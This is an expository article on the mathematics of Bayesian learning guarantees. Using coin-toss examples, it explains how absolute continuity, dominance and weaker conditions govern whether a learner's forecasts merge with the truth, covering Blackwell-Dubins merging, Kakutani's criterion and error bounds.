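# Absolute continuity and the limits of Bayesian learning guarantees

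## Sequences, priors and what a learning guarantee promises

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the courses of events it considers possible, and revises it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Since the early 1960s, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have proved a family of theorems showing that such a learner eventually predicts well if its prior meets some condition linking it to the process that actually produces the data. The best-known condition is absolute continuity, which requires the prior to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process. This condition is more demanding than it sounds, and a learner who does not know the true process cannot check it.

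Coin tosses are enough to introduce everything that the theorems need.

### Distributions over infinite sequences

Tossing a coin forever produces a single infinite sequence of heads (H) and tails (T), such as HTTHT… There are uncountably many such sequences, and a fair coin gives each one probability zero, so listing their individual probabilities would be useless. The probabilities of all finite beginnings are enough to specify a distribution. Under a fair coin, each beginning of length n has probability 1/2ⁿ. Under a coin with bias r, which lands heads with probability r, a beginning with h heads and t tails has probability rʰ(1−r)ᵗ. The only requirement is that the probabilities add up, so the probability of HT must equal that of HTH plus that of HTT, and so on for every beginning. The tosses need not be independent, or even random. A machine that prints HTHTHT… forever gives probability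 1 to every beginning of that sequence and 0 to all other beginnings.

Assigning probabilities to the finite beginnings fixes the probability of every event, where an event is any set of sequences that can be built from finite beginnings by taking complements and countable unions. Three tosses settle the event "the third toss is heads", but some events, such as "heads comes up infinitely often" and "the share of heads tends to 0.7", cannot be settled by any finite number of tosses. These two are tail events, meaning that for every n, the tosses from n onwards are enough to determine whether the event occurs (QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture in an online economics course, gives the exact definition). Altering the first million tosses therefore makes no difference to a tail event. "No toss ever lands tails" is not a tail event, because one early toss landing tails makes it false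 whatever follows. Tail events can perfectly distinguish coins with different biases. By the law of large numbers, the event that the share of heads tends to 0.7 has probability 1 for a coin with bias 0.7 and probability 0 for a fair coin.

The true source of the data is a distribution of this kind, P, and the learner is another, Q. After a beginning x, the learner's forecast of heads on the next toss is Q(xH)/Q(x). Conversely, any method that gives a forecast after every possible beginning determines a Q, because multiplying its forecasts together gives the probability of each beginning. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) starts the theory from the fact that predictors and data sources are mathematical objects of the same type. Whether learning succeeds then depends on how P and Q are related.

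### A learner built from a list of hypotheses

The usual way to build Q is to write down some hypotheses, each a distribution over sequences, and give them positive weights that sum to 1. The learner's overall prior prediction is the mixture, the weighted average

Q(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

After the learner sees x, Bayes' rule replaces each weight wᵢ with wᵢPᵢ(x)/Q(x). This shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave the observed tosses a higher probability. The learner's next forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts under the new weights.

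Suppose there are three hypotheses: a fair coin, a coin with bias 3/4, and the alternating machine that begins with heads. The first two tosses land heads.

| | Before any toss | After H | After HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the fair coin | 1/2 | 4/11 | 8/17 |
| Weight of the 3/4 coin | 1/4 | 3/11 | 9/17 |
| Weight of the alternating machine | 1/4 | 4/11 | 0 |
| Forecast of heads on the next toss | 11/16 | 17/44 | 43/68 |

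The first head raises the weight on the alternating machine, which gave it probability 1, so the forecast probability of another head drops to about 0.39. The second head reduces that weight to zero, where it would stay even if the next thousand tosses alternated perfectly.

That is an instance of something general. If an event A has prior probability zero and x is any beginning with Q(x) > 0, then

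Q(A | x) = Q(A and x)/Q(x) ≤ Q(A)/Q(x) = 0.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes an event with prior probability zero as refuted from the beginning, since no evidence can raise its probability. (If Q(x) is also zero, Bayes' rule gives 0/0, which is undefined.) This problem can go unnoticed with tail events. The learner in the table gives positive probability to every finite beginning, because the fair coin does, so it never sees a run of tosses it had ruled out. Yet it gives probability zero to the event that the share of heads tends to 0.6, since the share tends to 1/2 under two of its hypotheses and to 3/4 under the third. That probability is still zero after a million tosses with 60 per cent heads.

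### Equal credence in every bias

The obvious remedy is to allow every bias r between 0 and 1. The sum in the mixture then becomes an integral. If the learner spreads its credence evenly over these biases, the probability it assigns to a particular opening sequence of N tosses with h heads is the average of rʰ(1−r)ᴺ⁻ʰ over all r.

There is a way to find that average without calculus. Draw r at random between 0 and 1, and simulate each toss by drawing another such number and recording heads if it falls below r. That makes N+1 independent draws from the same distribution, so r is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Hence the number of heads is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, …, N, and each count has probability 1/(N+1). The different orders in which h heads can occur share that probability equally. Writing C(N,h) for the number of such orders,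 we get

Q(x) = 1 / [(N+1) · C(N,h)].

One more head turns N into N+1 and h into h+1. Dividing the new probability by the old one, and using C(N,h)/C(N+1,h+1) = (h+1)/(N+1), gives the forecast of heads:

Q(xH)/Q(x) = (h+1)/(N+2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Any particular sequence of 10 tosses with 7 heads has probability 1/(11 × 120) = 1/1320, and the same sequence followed by another head has probability 1/(12 × 165) = 1/1980. The forecast probability of heads on the eleventh toss is therefore 1320/1980 = 8/12, or two thirds, compared with a raw frequency of 0.7. The rule behaves as though the learner had seen one extra head and one extra tail before starting, and the effect of those two imagined tosses shrinks as N grows.

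Other priors over the bias change the forecast but not its form. QuantEcon gives the example of a sceptic and an optimist whose forecasts of heads before any toss are 1/9 and 8/9. The same 7 heads in 10 tosses would bring their forecasts to 8/19 and 15/19, about 0.42 and 0.79, so the prior still has a considerable effect after ten tosses.

Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. If the sun has risen every day for five thousand years, the rule puts the odds on tomorrow's sunrise at better than 1.8 million to one. Ryabko uses the example to point out that sunrises on different days are plainly not independent tosses of one coin, and that models that are wrong in this way remain in constant use because they are convenient. One can typically prove that the forecast error shrinks fast under a model's assumptions, but the proofs no longer apply if those assumptions fail.

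### Measuring how well a learner predicts

A learning guarantee needs a measure of performance, and the standard one for probability forecasts is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Log loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If a forecaster gives heads a probability of two thirds, the loss is 0.58 bits if the coin lands heads and 1.58 bits if it lands tails. A forecast of one half has a loss of exactly 1 bit either way. If the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of zero, the loss is infinite.

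*Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022) explains that successive log losses add up to −log Q(x), because successive forecasts multiply to Q(x), the probability of the whole beginning. For the ten tosses with 7 heads, the Laplace learner's total loss is log 1320, or 10.37 bits. Forecasting a 0.7 chance of heads every time would have given a total loss of 8.81 bits.

The difference, 1.55 bits, is the learner's regret against the best fixed bias in hindsight. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a stated comparison. Against a forecaster who assigns probability one half to every toss, the regret on the same ten tosses is 0.37 bits. One can average regret over the data that a source produces or take the worst case over all sequences. For ten tosses, the Laplace learner's worst-case regret against the best fixed bias is log 11, or 3.46 bits, and it occurs when all ten land the same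 way.

The expected regret in log loss, compared with a forecaster who knows P, is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q. For a single toss, it is the sum, over heads and tails, of P's probability times log(P's probability/Q's probability). If the coin has bias 3/4 and the learner forecasts one half, the divergence is 0.75 × log 1.5 + 0.25 × log 0.5, or about 0.19 bits. A learner who never changes that forecast has an expected regret of about 19 bits over a hundred tosses. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric, since a fair coin and a forecast of 3/4 give about 0.21 bits.

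The choice of loss matters because a learner can make good guesses with incorrect beliefs. Leike counts wrong guesses instead of bits, and gives the example of a coin with bias 1/3 and a learner who is sure that the bias is 1/4. The learner and someone who knows the truth both guess tails every time, so the learner's regret in errors stays at zero. Its regret in log loss keeps growing by about 0.025 bits a toss.

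### Predictors and agents

Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, lets the learner act on its forecasts rather than only watch, but assumes that its actions do not influence the environment. If the learner bets on a coin toss, for example, the bet does not affect how the coin lands, and the learner sees the result whichever way it bet.

An agent is a learner whose actions affect what it sees. Suppose an agent must choose each round between tossing a red coin and a blue one, and wins a prize for heads. It is confident that red is fair and that blue rarely lands heads, so it tosses red every time. Its forecasts of red may become excellent, but it learns nothing about blue. If blue lands heads nine times in ten, the agent keeps missing prizes without ever finding out. In Leike's formal treatment, the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the environment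 jointly produce one distribution over histories. Results about prediction carry over to that distribution, but it describes only what happens under the policy the agent follows, so a guarantee of accurate forecasts does not by itself guarantee that the agent acts well.

### What a guarantee says, and on what condition

A learning guarantee is a statement about performance that holds if the truth meets a stated condition. The simplest one takes a single line to prove. A mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so Q(x) is at least wᵢPᵢ(x) for every hypothesis on the list. Taking logarithms,

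−log Q(x) ≤ −log Pᵢ(x) + log(1/wᵢ).

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) states that the mixture's regret against the best hypothesis in hindsight is at most a constant that depends only on that hypothesis's prior weight. In the three-hypothesis example, the learner can never fall more than 2 bits behind the 3/4 coin, regardless of the number of tosses.

The results so far hold wherever the data come from. The condition is needed to replace "nearly as good as one of my hypotheses" with "nearly as good as the truth". If the truth is on the list, with weight w, the same inequality bounds the total Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q, over all time, by log(1/w). Hutter derives from this a limit on how often the learner can be badly wrong. With a weight of 1/4, the expected number of tosses on which its forecast differs from the true probability by more than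 0.1 is at most 139.

A learning problem is realizable if the learner's hypothesis class contains the truth. If the class does not contain the truth, the prior is misspecified. Hutter remarks that realizability is no serious constraint when the class is large enough, but even a very large class can exclude the truth. The class used by AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent, includes every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers an AIXI whose environment contains a second AIXI. No program can approximate that environment's probabilities from below, so it lies outside the class, and analyses that assume realizability do not apply.

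Ryabko points out that without any assumption about either the source or the forecasters one compares with, the best available guarantee is that of forecasting one half on every toss. But good prediction may not require the truth to be on the list with positive weight. The Laplace learner spreads its credence over a continuum of biases, so the single bias 0.7 has weight zero and log(1/w) is infinite, but on a coin with that bias the forecast (h+1)/(N+2) still tends to 0.7. Giving every finite beginning positive probability is not enough, because a learner certain that the coin is fair does that and forecasts one half forever, whatever it sees. What condition between these two must Q and P satisfy for the learner to predict well?

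## Dominance, absolute continuity and weaker ways for a prior to cover the truth

Leike orders the conditions under which a prior covers the truth from strongest to weakest. They range from the truth being on the learner's list with positive weight to, roughly, every finite beginning having positive probability. The four most important are dominance, absolute continuity, weak dominance and local absolute continuity. Each implies the next, and none of the implications can be reversed.

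### Four conditions, from strongest to weakest

Q dominates P if there is a constant c > 0 such that

Q(x) ≥ c·P(x) for every finite sequence x.

A mixture dominates every hypothesis on its list, with c equal to that hypothesis's weight. Conversely, if Q dominates P with a constant c below 1, then (Q − cP)/(1 − c) is never negative and has total probability 1, so it is also a distribution. Q is therefore a mixture of P, with weight c, and this other distribution, with weight 1 − c. Dominating the truth amounts to having it on the list, even if the learner never wrote one. Game theorists call this having a grain of truth.

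Absolute continuity, written P ≪ Q, concerns events of every kind, including tail events:

if Q(A) = 0, then P(A) = 0, for every event A.

Equivalently, anything the learner is certain of before the first toss must be true with probability 1 under P. The condition is one-sided, because Q may give positive probability to events that have probability 0 under P, as it usually does when the learner has several hypotheses.

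Absolute continuity can also be defined with small probabilities instead of zero probabilities. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any event with Q-probability below δ has P-probability below ε. Under dominance, δ = cε works. Under absolute continuity alone, δ may have to be far smaller, and there is no limit on how hard it is to find. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, define a stricter relation in which a program must be able to compute a suitable δ from ε.

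Weak dominance lets the factor c shrink as tosses accumulate, provided that it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Writing x₁…xₜ for the first t tosses, the requirement is that, with P-probability 1,

(1/t) · log[Q(x₁…xₜ)/P(x₁…xₜ)] → 0.

Local absolute continuity restricts absolute continuity to finite sequences x, requiring that if Q(x) = 0, then P(x) = 0. Leike calls this an extremely weak property, but without it the learner has a positive probability of seeing a finite sequence to which it had assigned probability zero.

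### The likelihood ratio as a common test

The likelihood ratio Q/P is enough to tell the four conditions apart. Let P generate a sequence of tosses. After each toss, the ratio is the probability of all the tosses so far under Q divided by their probability under P. It starts at 1, and its negative logarithm is the learner's regret in log loss against a forecaster who knows P.

| Condition | Ratio Q/P along a sequence from P | Regret against a forecaster who knows P |
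|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Never below a fixed c > 0, whatever the sequence | Never above log(1/c) |
| Absolute continuity | With P-probability 1, does not tend to 0 | Settles at a finite amount, which depends on the sequence |
| Weak dominance | May tend to 0, but more slowly than exponentially | May grow without limit, but the average per toss tends to 0 |
| Local absolute continuity | Positive after every toss | Finite after every toss |

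After a beginning x, the ratio's expected next value under P is the sum, over the next outcome a (heads or tails), of P(xa)/P(x) times Q(xa)/P(xa). This sum equals the current value, Q(x)/P(x), or less if Q gives probability to an outcome that is impossible under P. A process whose expected next value equals its current one is a martingale, and a theorem of Joseph Doob's implies that a martingale that never goes negative converges to a finite limit with probability 1. The theorem does not determine whether the limit is zero or, if it is, how fast the ratio approaches it.

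A short proof shows why a non-zero limit amounts to absolute continuity, even though absolute continuity is a statement about every event. Let Z be the event that Q/P tends to 0, so that P/Q grows without limit. Every beginning x at which P/Q first reaches some large number M has Q(x) ≤ P(x)/M. No two of these beginnings can occur in the same sequence, so their total Q-probability is at most 1/M. Since M can be arbitrarily large, Q(Z) = 0. If Z has positive probability under P, then Z is an event that the learner wrongly ruled out.

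Conversely, suppose that Z has P-probability zero, and take any event A with Q(A) = 0. For any c > 0, consider the sequences on which the ratio never drops below c. All of their beginnings satisfy the dominance inequality, so the part of A among them has P-probability at most Q(A)/c, which is zero. Every sequence outside a set of P-probability zero is included for some c among 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Hence P(A) = 0.

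*Algorithmic randomness and monotone complexity on product space* (2009) states that P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if the ratio tends to 0 with P-probability 0. If the ratio tends to 0 with P-probability 1, the two are mutually singular, meaning that some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other.

P can also be neither absolutely continuous with respect to Q nor singular to it. Suppose that either a fair coin or a coin with bias 0.6 is chosen with equal chances and then tossed forever, while the learner is certain that the coin is fair. Q/P tends to 2 if the fair coin was chosen and to 0 if the other was. Whether the learner's certainty does lasting harm therefore depends on which coin was chosen.

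### A fair coin against a coin with bias 0.6

Now let P be the distribution for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, and let Q still be the distribution for a fair coin. Every outcome of the first n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ under Q and at least 0.4ⁿ under P. Both probabilities are positive, so local absolute continuity holds in both directions. But the event that the share of heads tends to 0.6 has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the two distributions are mutually singular.

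The ratio shows the separation building up. Each head multiplies Q/P by 0.5/0.6, or 5/6, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5/0.4, or 5/4. The average change in its natural logarithm is

0.6 × ln(5/6) + 0.4 × ln(5/4) ≈ −0.109 + 0.089 = −0.020.

A nat, the unit of log loss under natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits, so the learner loses about 0.020 nats per toss relative to someone who knows the bias. After 1,000 tosses the ratio is typically around e⁻²⁰, or two parts in a billion, and in about two runs out of three it lies between e⁻²⁶ and e⁻¹⁴. After 100 tosses the fair coin still has the higher likelihood in nearly one run in five. But the ratio declines exponentially in the long run, so even weak dominance fails, and only the weakest of the four conditions holds.

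Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, turn the same kind of disagreement into a bet. For example, suppose one person believes the coin is fair and another believes it lands heads with probability 0.6. The first pays the second 9 dollars for each head and receives 11 dollars for each tail. The first expects to gain a dollar a toss (0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9), and so does the second (0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11). Both are certain that they will average this gain in the long run, though only one of them can be right.

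They conclude more generally that absolute continuity is a strict condition. If the learner is certain that a running statistic converges to a particular value, the statistic must converge to that value with probability 1 under the truth. This must hold for every statistic that can be defined on the sequence, so one disagreement is enough to break absolute continuity.

### Why "outside the prior's support" is a loose name

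The phrase "the truth lies outside the prior's support" has at least two readings, and neither gives the right condition for describing a learner of this kind.

The topological support of Q is the set of infinite sequences whose every finite beginning has positive probability under Q. Q has full support if this set contains every sequence, which Huttegger and colleagues assume throughout their paper. P is locally absolutely continuous with respect to Q exactly when the topological support of P lies inside that of Q. The fair coin has full support, so every distribution is locally absolutely continuous with respect to it, including the coin with bias 0.6 and a machine that alternates heads and tails forever.

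Topological support is too coarse to establish absolute continuity because it depends only on whether each finite beginning has positive probability. Any beginning can continue so that the share of heads tends to 0.5 or to 0.6. Sequences of the two kinds are therefore arbitrarily close together, and any set defined by finite beginnings that contains sequences of the first kind also contains sequences of the second. Absolute continuity, however, depends on how Q distributes probability between the two kinds.

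On the other reading, the support is the set of hypotheses to which the learner gives positive weight. If the learner's list contains only the fair coin, the coin with bias 0.6 is outside the support in this sense. But a truth can be missing from the list and still be absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture, as the next example shows. The phrase is even more ambiguous for continuous priors, because a prior spread evenly over all biases has 0.6 in its support but gives that single bias zero weight.

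Miller and Sanchirico trace the confusion to intuitions that are correct for finite sets. With finitely many outcomes, every distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the uniform one, and a learner can avoid dogmatism just by giving each outcome some probability. But on infinite sequences, the uniform distribution is that of repeated fair coin tosses, which they call highly "opinionated".

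### Altering the fair coin along a single sequence

Leike uses a slightly modified fair coin to show that dominance and absolute continuity differ. Let Q be a fair coin, and let P give heads a probability of 2/3 on every toss until the first tail and 1/2 afterwards.

After n heads in a row, the ratio Q/P is (3/4)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. So no constant c works for every finite sequence, and Q does not dominate P. But P eventually produces a tail with probability 1. The first tail multiplies the ratio by (1/2)/(1/3), or 3/2, and the ratio then stays fixed because the two distributions agree about everything that follows. If the first toss lands tails, the ratio stays at 1.5. If the first tail comes after ten heads, it stays at about 0.084. The ratio tends to zero only on the sequence of all heads, which has probability zero under P. So P ≪ Q, even though the learner has a single hypothesis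 and it is false.

Leike describes this as punching a hole in the fair coin at one infinite sequence, and adds that one could punch countably many such holes without losing absolute continuity. If the truth P is deterministic, however, absolute continuity implies dominance. Q must then give the one true sequence some positive probability c, so it gives every beginning of that sequence probability at least c and therefore dominates P.

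Huttegger and colleagues study, among other relations, a condition that requires the expected regret (the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q) to stay below some finite bound as tosses accumulate. Dominance implies this condition, which in turn implies absolute continuity. Leike's altered coin meets the condition, since the learner's expected regret over all time is about 0.17 nats.

The learner's expected regret can be infinite even when P ≪ Q and the regret is finite on every sequence that P produces. Suppose P generates N heads and a tail, followed by fair coin flips, where N is drawn with probability proportional to 1/N². The ratio still settles at a positive value with probability 1, so P ≪ Q. But the regret after N heads is roughly N × ln 2, and multiplying this by 1/N² and summing over all N gives an infinite expectation.

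Leike also considers a version of dominance in which the constant may shrink at a stated rate as the sequence gets longer. This version does not fit neatly into the order of the four conditions. For the altered coin, the constant would have to shrink as fast as (3/4)ᵗ, because the inequality must hold even on a run of all heads, although under P such a run eventually ends with probability 1.

### Kakutani's criterion for independent tosses

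In these examples the truth either differs from a fair coin by a fixed amount forever or soon becomes identical to it. A truth that approaches the fair coin gradually may or may not be absolutely continuous with respect to it. Shizuo Kakutani's 1948 theorem gives the criterion when the tosses are independent. Levin, Pemantle and Peres state it for coins in *A Phase Transition in Random Coin Tossing*.

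Suppose that toss t lands heads with probability 1/2 + εₜ, and that no toss is certain to land a particular way. If the sum ε₁² + ε₂² + … is finite, this distribution and the fair-coin distribution are equivalent, meaning that each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. If the sum is infinite, they are mutually singular.

Squares appear because the evidence in a toss grows with the square of the deviation. For small εₜ, the expected regret on one toss is about 2εₜ² nats, so a deviation half as large yields a quarter of the evidence. (With a deviation of 0.1 the formula gives the 0.020 nats found above.)

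*A Goldbach-Type Problem for Random Multiplicative Functions* (2026) contains a short proof that a finite sum makes P absolutely continuous with respect to the fair coin. The inverse ratio P/Q is a product with one factor per toss, 1 + 2εₜ for heads and 1 − 2εₜ for tails. If the coin is fair, each factor has mean 1 and mean square 1 + 4εₜ². The mean square of the whole product therefore never exceeds exp(4 × the sum of the squares), however many tosses there are. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this bound into a statement about events:

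P(A)² ≤ Q(A) × exp(4 × the sum of the squares).

An event with Q-probability zero must then have P-probability zero as well.

When the squares εₜ² have an infinite sum, QuantEcon sketches an argument that uses √(Q/P), the square root of the likelihood ratio. Its expected value under P is again a product, and the factor for toss t is about 1 − εₜ²/2, so the product tends to zero. Since √(Q/P) is never negative and converges with P-probability 1, its limit must be zero with P-probability 1. By the likelihood-ratio test, the distributions are singular.

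### Two coins that drift towards fairness

The next two truths both approach a fair coin as t increases from 1. One has εₜ = 1/(t+2), and the other has εₜ = 1/(2√(t+1)), which shrinks more slowly. The learner is still certain that the coin is fair, and the coin with bias 0.6 is included for comparison.

| | εₜ = 1/(t+2) | εₜ = 1/(2√(t+1)) | εₜ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of heads on toss 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.516 | 0.6 |
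| Sum of the squares | 0.39 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Expected regret after 1,000 tosses, in nats | 0.82 | 3.3 | 20.1 |
| Expected regret after 1,000,000 tosses, in nats | 0.82 | 6.8 | 20,136 |
| Strongest condition that holds | Absolute continuity | Weak dominance | Local absolute continuity |

In the first case, the inequality above becomes P(A) ≤ 2.2 × √Q(A), so if the learner gives an event a probability of one in a million, its true probability is at most about 0.0022. Dominance still fails, because on a run of n heads the ratio Q/P is 12/((n+3)(n+4)), which falls below any positive constant as n grows. Absolute continuity can therefore hold without dominance even when the truth has no peculiar switch in it.

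The second case is the more surprising one. The learner's forecast of one half is wrong by only 0.016 on toss 1,000 and by 0.0005 on toss 1,000,000, and the error keeps shrinking to zero. Its forecasts of the next toss converge to the true probabilities although P and Q are mutually singular. (QuantEcon finds the same divide for draws from a normal distribution whose mean shrinks like 1/t or like 1/√t.)

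Some tail event must separate these two distributions. The limiting share of heads is one half under both, but a weighted count distinguishes them. We score each head as +1 and each tail as −1, divide the score of toss t by √(t+1), and add up the results. We then divide the total after n tosses by 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n+1). As n grows, this statistic tends to 1 under P and to 0 under the fair coin. It converges so slowly that its standard deviation is still about 0.27 after a million tosses of a fair coin. The learner is certain that the limit is 0, and no amount of data will change that, but the resulting error in its predictions shrinks with each toss.

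A learner that only has to predict the next toss therefore needs less than absolute continuity. Absolute continuity matters for strong merging, in which the learner's probabilities for all future events, including tail events, converge to the true ones.

### When the tosses depend on one another

Kakutani's criterion relies on independence. Levin and colleagues study a hidden random process that keeps returning to its starting point. At each step, someone tosses a biased coin if the process is at its starting point and a fair coin otherwise. An observer sees only the results. Let uₙ be the probability that the process is at its starting point at time n, and let θ be the biased coin's bias, where 0 means the coin is fair and 1 means it always lands heads. The overall probability of heads on toss n is then 1/2 + θuₙ/2.

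Harris and Keane had earlier shown that the observed sequence is singular to a fair coin if the squares of the uₙ have an infinite sum, and absolutely continuous with respect to it if the sum is finite and θ is small enough. They conjectured that the size of θ does not matter, just as it does not for independent tosses, where multiplying every deviation by the same factor cannot make a finite sum infinite.

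Levin and colleagues proved the conjecture false. For some hidden processes, absolute continuity holds below a critical bias, and the distributions are singular above it. Runs of heads explain the difference. In n tosses of a fair coin, the longest run of heads is about log₂ n. A hidden process that tends to linger at its starting point, combined with a strongly biased coin, keeps producing runs that exceed log₂ n by a fixed percentage. These runs distinguish the tosses from those of a fair coin, even though the overall probability of heads still tends to one half and the squared deviations still have a finite sum.

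## Merging of opinions: what absolute continuity guarantees

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem about absolute continuity in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Unlike Kakutani's criterion, which requires independent tosses, their theorem allows any dependence between tosses.

### The theorem

If P ≪ Q, then with P-probability 1,

sup |P(A | x₁…xₜ) − Q(A | x₁…xₜ)| → 0 as t → ∞,

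where x₁…xₜ are the first t tosses and "sup" stands for the least upper bound over all events A. The quantity on the left is the total variation distance between the true distribution and the learner's, given what both have seen. It lies between 0 and 1.

This is strong merging. On almost every sequence that P produces, for any positive margin, such as 0.01, there is a time after which the learner's probability for every event is within that margin of the true one. This includes tail events, such as the share of heads tending to 3/4. The learner from the first section, whose list consists of a fair coin, a coin with bias 3/4 and an alternating machine, starts with probability 1/4 for this event. If the coin does have bias 3/4, that probability tends to 1, although the learner has seen only finitely many tosses at any time.

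The theorem also requires both distributions to be countably additive, meaning that the probability of a countable union of non-overlapping events is the sum of their probabilities. Every P and Q in the earlier sections has this property. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, note that Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference do not require it, and that the theorem can fail without it. Two distributions that are only finitely additive can give every finite beginning the same probability but give some tail event different probabilities. Both are absolutely continuous with respect to their average, but no finite amount of data can distinguish them, so a learner who believes the average merges with neither.

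### A proof by betting

Blackwell and Dubins relied on martingale convergence in their proof. Miller and Sanchirico instead gave a proof by contradiction that uses little more than a law of large numbers. Their proof starts from the bet that two people could make if they disagreed about a coin's bias, and extends it to any lasting disagreement.

Suppose that merging fails. Then there are an ε > 0 and a set D of sequences, with P(D) > 0, on which P and Q infinitely often assign some future event probabilities that differ by more than ε. (The size of the difference may vary between sequences, but at least one of the values 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … must work as ε for a set of positive probability.) These events may be tail events, and a bet on a tail event could never be settled. But events that finitely many tosses settle can approximate any event as closely as we like, so the probabilities under P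 and Q also differ by more than ε for one of these simpler events.

Each time this happens, the learner makes a bet with an opponent who knows P. Let C be the disputed event, and let p and q be its probabilities under P and Q, given the tosses so far. The learner pays the opponent

(2 − p − q)/(p − q) dollars if C occurs, and −(p + q)/(p − q) dollars if it does not,

where a negative payment goes from the opponent to the learner. Under P, the opponent's expected gain is

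[p(2 − p − q) − (1 − p)(p + q)]/(p − q) = 1.

Replacing the probability p of C with q gives −1, so the learner also expects to gain a dollar. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the payments are 9 dollars and −11 dollars, as in the earlier bet on a coin. No payment exceeds 2/ε dollars, because p and q differ by more than ε.

The two wait for each bet to pay out before making the next, and on a sequence in D there is always a next one. The bets are not independent, since the disputed events and the payments depend on earlier tosses. But whatever has happened before, the opponent's expected gain on the next bet is one dollar under P and minus one dollar under Q. The deviations from these expected values are therefore uncorrelated, and they have a common bound, which is enough for a law of large numbers. On D, the opponent's average gain per bet tends to 1 with P-probability 1, and under Q it tends to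 −1 instead. (Outside D the bets may run out. Miller and Sanchirico fill the gaps with imaginary payments equal to the expected gain, which changes nothing on D.)

Let W be the event that the sequence lies in D and the opponent's average gain tends to one dollar. Then P(W) = P(D) > 0 but Q(W) = 0, which contradicts P ≪ Q.

Only that last step uses absolute continuity. The earlier steps hold for any P and Q that give every finite beginning positive probability. So lasting disagreement always produces a long-run average about which the two sides are certain of different things. Absolute continuity prevents lasting disagreement by ruling out all such averages.

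Miller and Sanchirico take this as a reason to doubt how much the theorem explains. They suggest thinking of a distribution as a tree with a separate forecast at every branching point. If someone filled in two trees at random, there would be no reason to expect their forecasts to be similar far out. Bayes' rule does not bring the forecasts together, because it only translates between a prior over whole sequences and the forecasts at the branching points. The similarity has to come from the prior, and the assumption of absolute continuity supplies it.

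### The converse

Kalai and Lehrer (1994) proved in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* that strong merging also implies absolute continuity if Q gives positive probability to every finite beginning that can occur.

To see why, suppose that Q(A) = 0 for some event A with P(A) > 0. The learner's probability for A is then zero after every beginning. The true probability P(A | x₁…xₜ) changes as tosses arrive, but its average over all beginnings of length t, weighted by their probabilities under P, is always P(A). The expected gap between the two probabilities therefore equals P(A) at every time t, so the gap cannot tend to zero with P-probability 1.

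Without the proviso about finite beginnings, a learner's forecasts could merge with the truth even though it had ruled out something that happened. For example, it could give probability zero to tails on the first toss and, if the toss lands tails, adopt the true distribution by some rule other than Bayes'. If a learner never sees a finite beginning to which it gave probability zero, absolute continuity is both necessary and sufficient for strong merging.

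Strong merging can fail even when the learner's error on the next toss shrinks to zero. This happens for the coin that drifts slowly towards fairness, with εₜ = 1/(2√(t+1)), if the learner is certain that the coin is fair. Some tail event then has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, and this remains true after every toss, so the total variation distance stays at 1.

### Error bounds when the truth has a known weight

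Strong merging does not limit how many mistakes the learner makes before its forecasts become accurate. But if the truth is on the learner's list with weight w, the bound from the first section limits the total expected divergence to ln(1/w) nats, which is 6.9 nats for a weight of 1/1000.

If the truth is deterministic, a learner that always guesses the outcome it considers more probable makes at most log₂(1/w) errors in total. When it guesses wrong, it gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so that toss at least halves Q(x), the probability of everything seen so far. But Q(x) can never drop below w. With w = 1/1000, the learner makes at most nine errors, however long the sequence, because nine halvings give 1/512 and a tenth would give 1/1024, which is below w. With a weight of one in a million, it makes at most 19.

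When the truth is random, even a forecaster who knows P guesses wrong some of the time, so we count how many more errors the learner makes than that forecaster. Leike shows that if the true probability of heads always differs from one half by at least ε, the expected number of extra errors over all time is at most ln(1/w)/ε, where w is the learner's prior weight on P. For a coin with bias 0.6 and a prior weight of 1/1000, this bound is about 69. If the true probability can come arbitrarily close to one half, the general bound, which builds on Hutter's work, also contains a term that grows with the square root of the number of errors the informed forecaster makes.

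None of these bounds limits when the errors occur. Suppose the learner gives weight 1/1000 to the truth, which is heads forever, and the remaining weight to a machine that prints a million heads and then tails forever. The learner guesses the first million tosses correctly and makes its only error on the next one. So a long record of correct guesses is no sign that the learner has already made its errors.

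### Error bounds from absolute continuity alone

If P ≪ Q but the truth has no weight of its own, log(1/w) is no longer available. Leike obtains a different kind of bound by adapting the betting argument. Let E_Q(t) be the number of wrong guesses the learner makes in the first t tosses, and E_P(t) the number made by a forecaster who knows P. With P-probability 1, there is a finite number C such that, for all large t,

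√E_Q(t) − √E_P(t) ≤ C · √(log log t).

Multiplying out shows that the learner's extra errors grow no faster than log log t + √(E_P(t) · log log t), up to a constant factor. With natural logarithms, log log t is about 2.6 after a million tosses and 3.3 after a trillion, so the bound has almost the same form as the one for a truth with positive weight.

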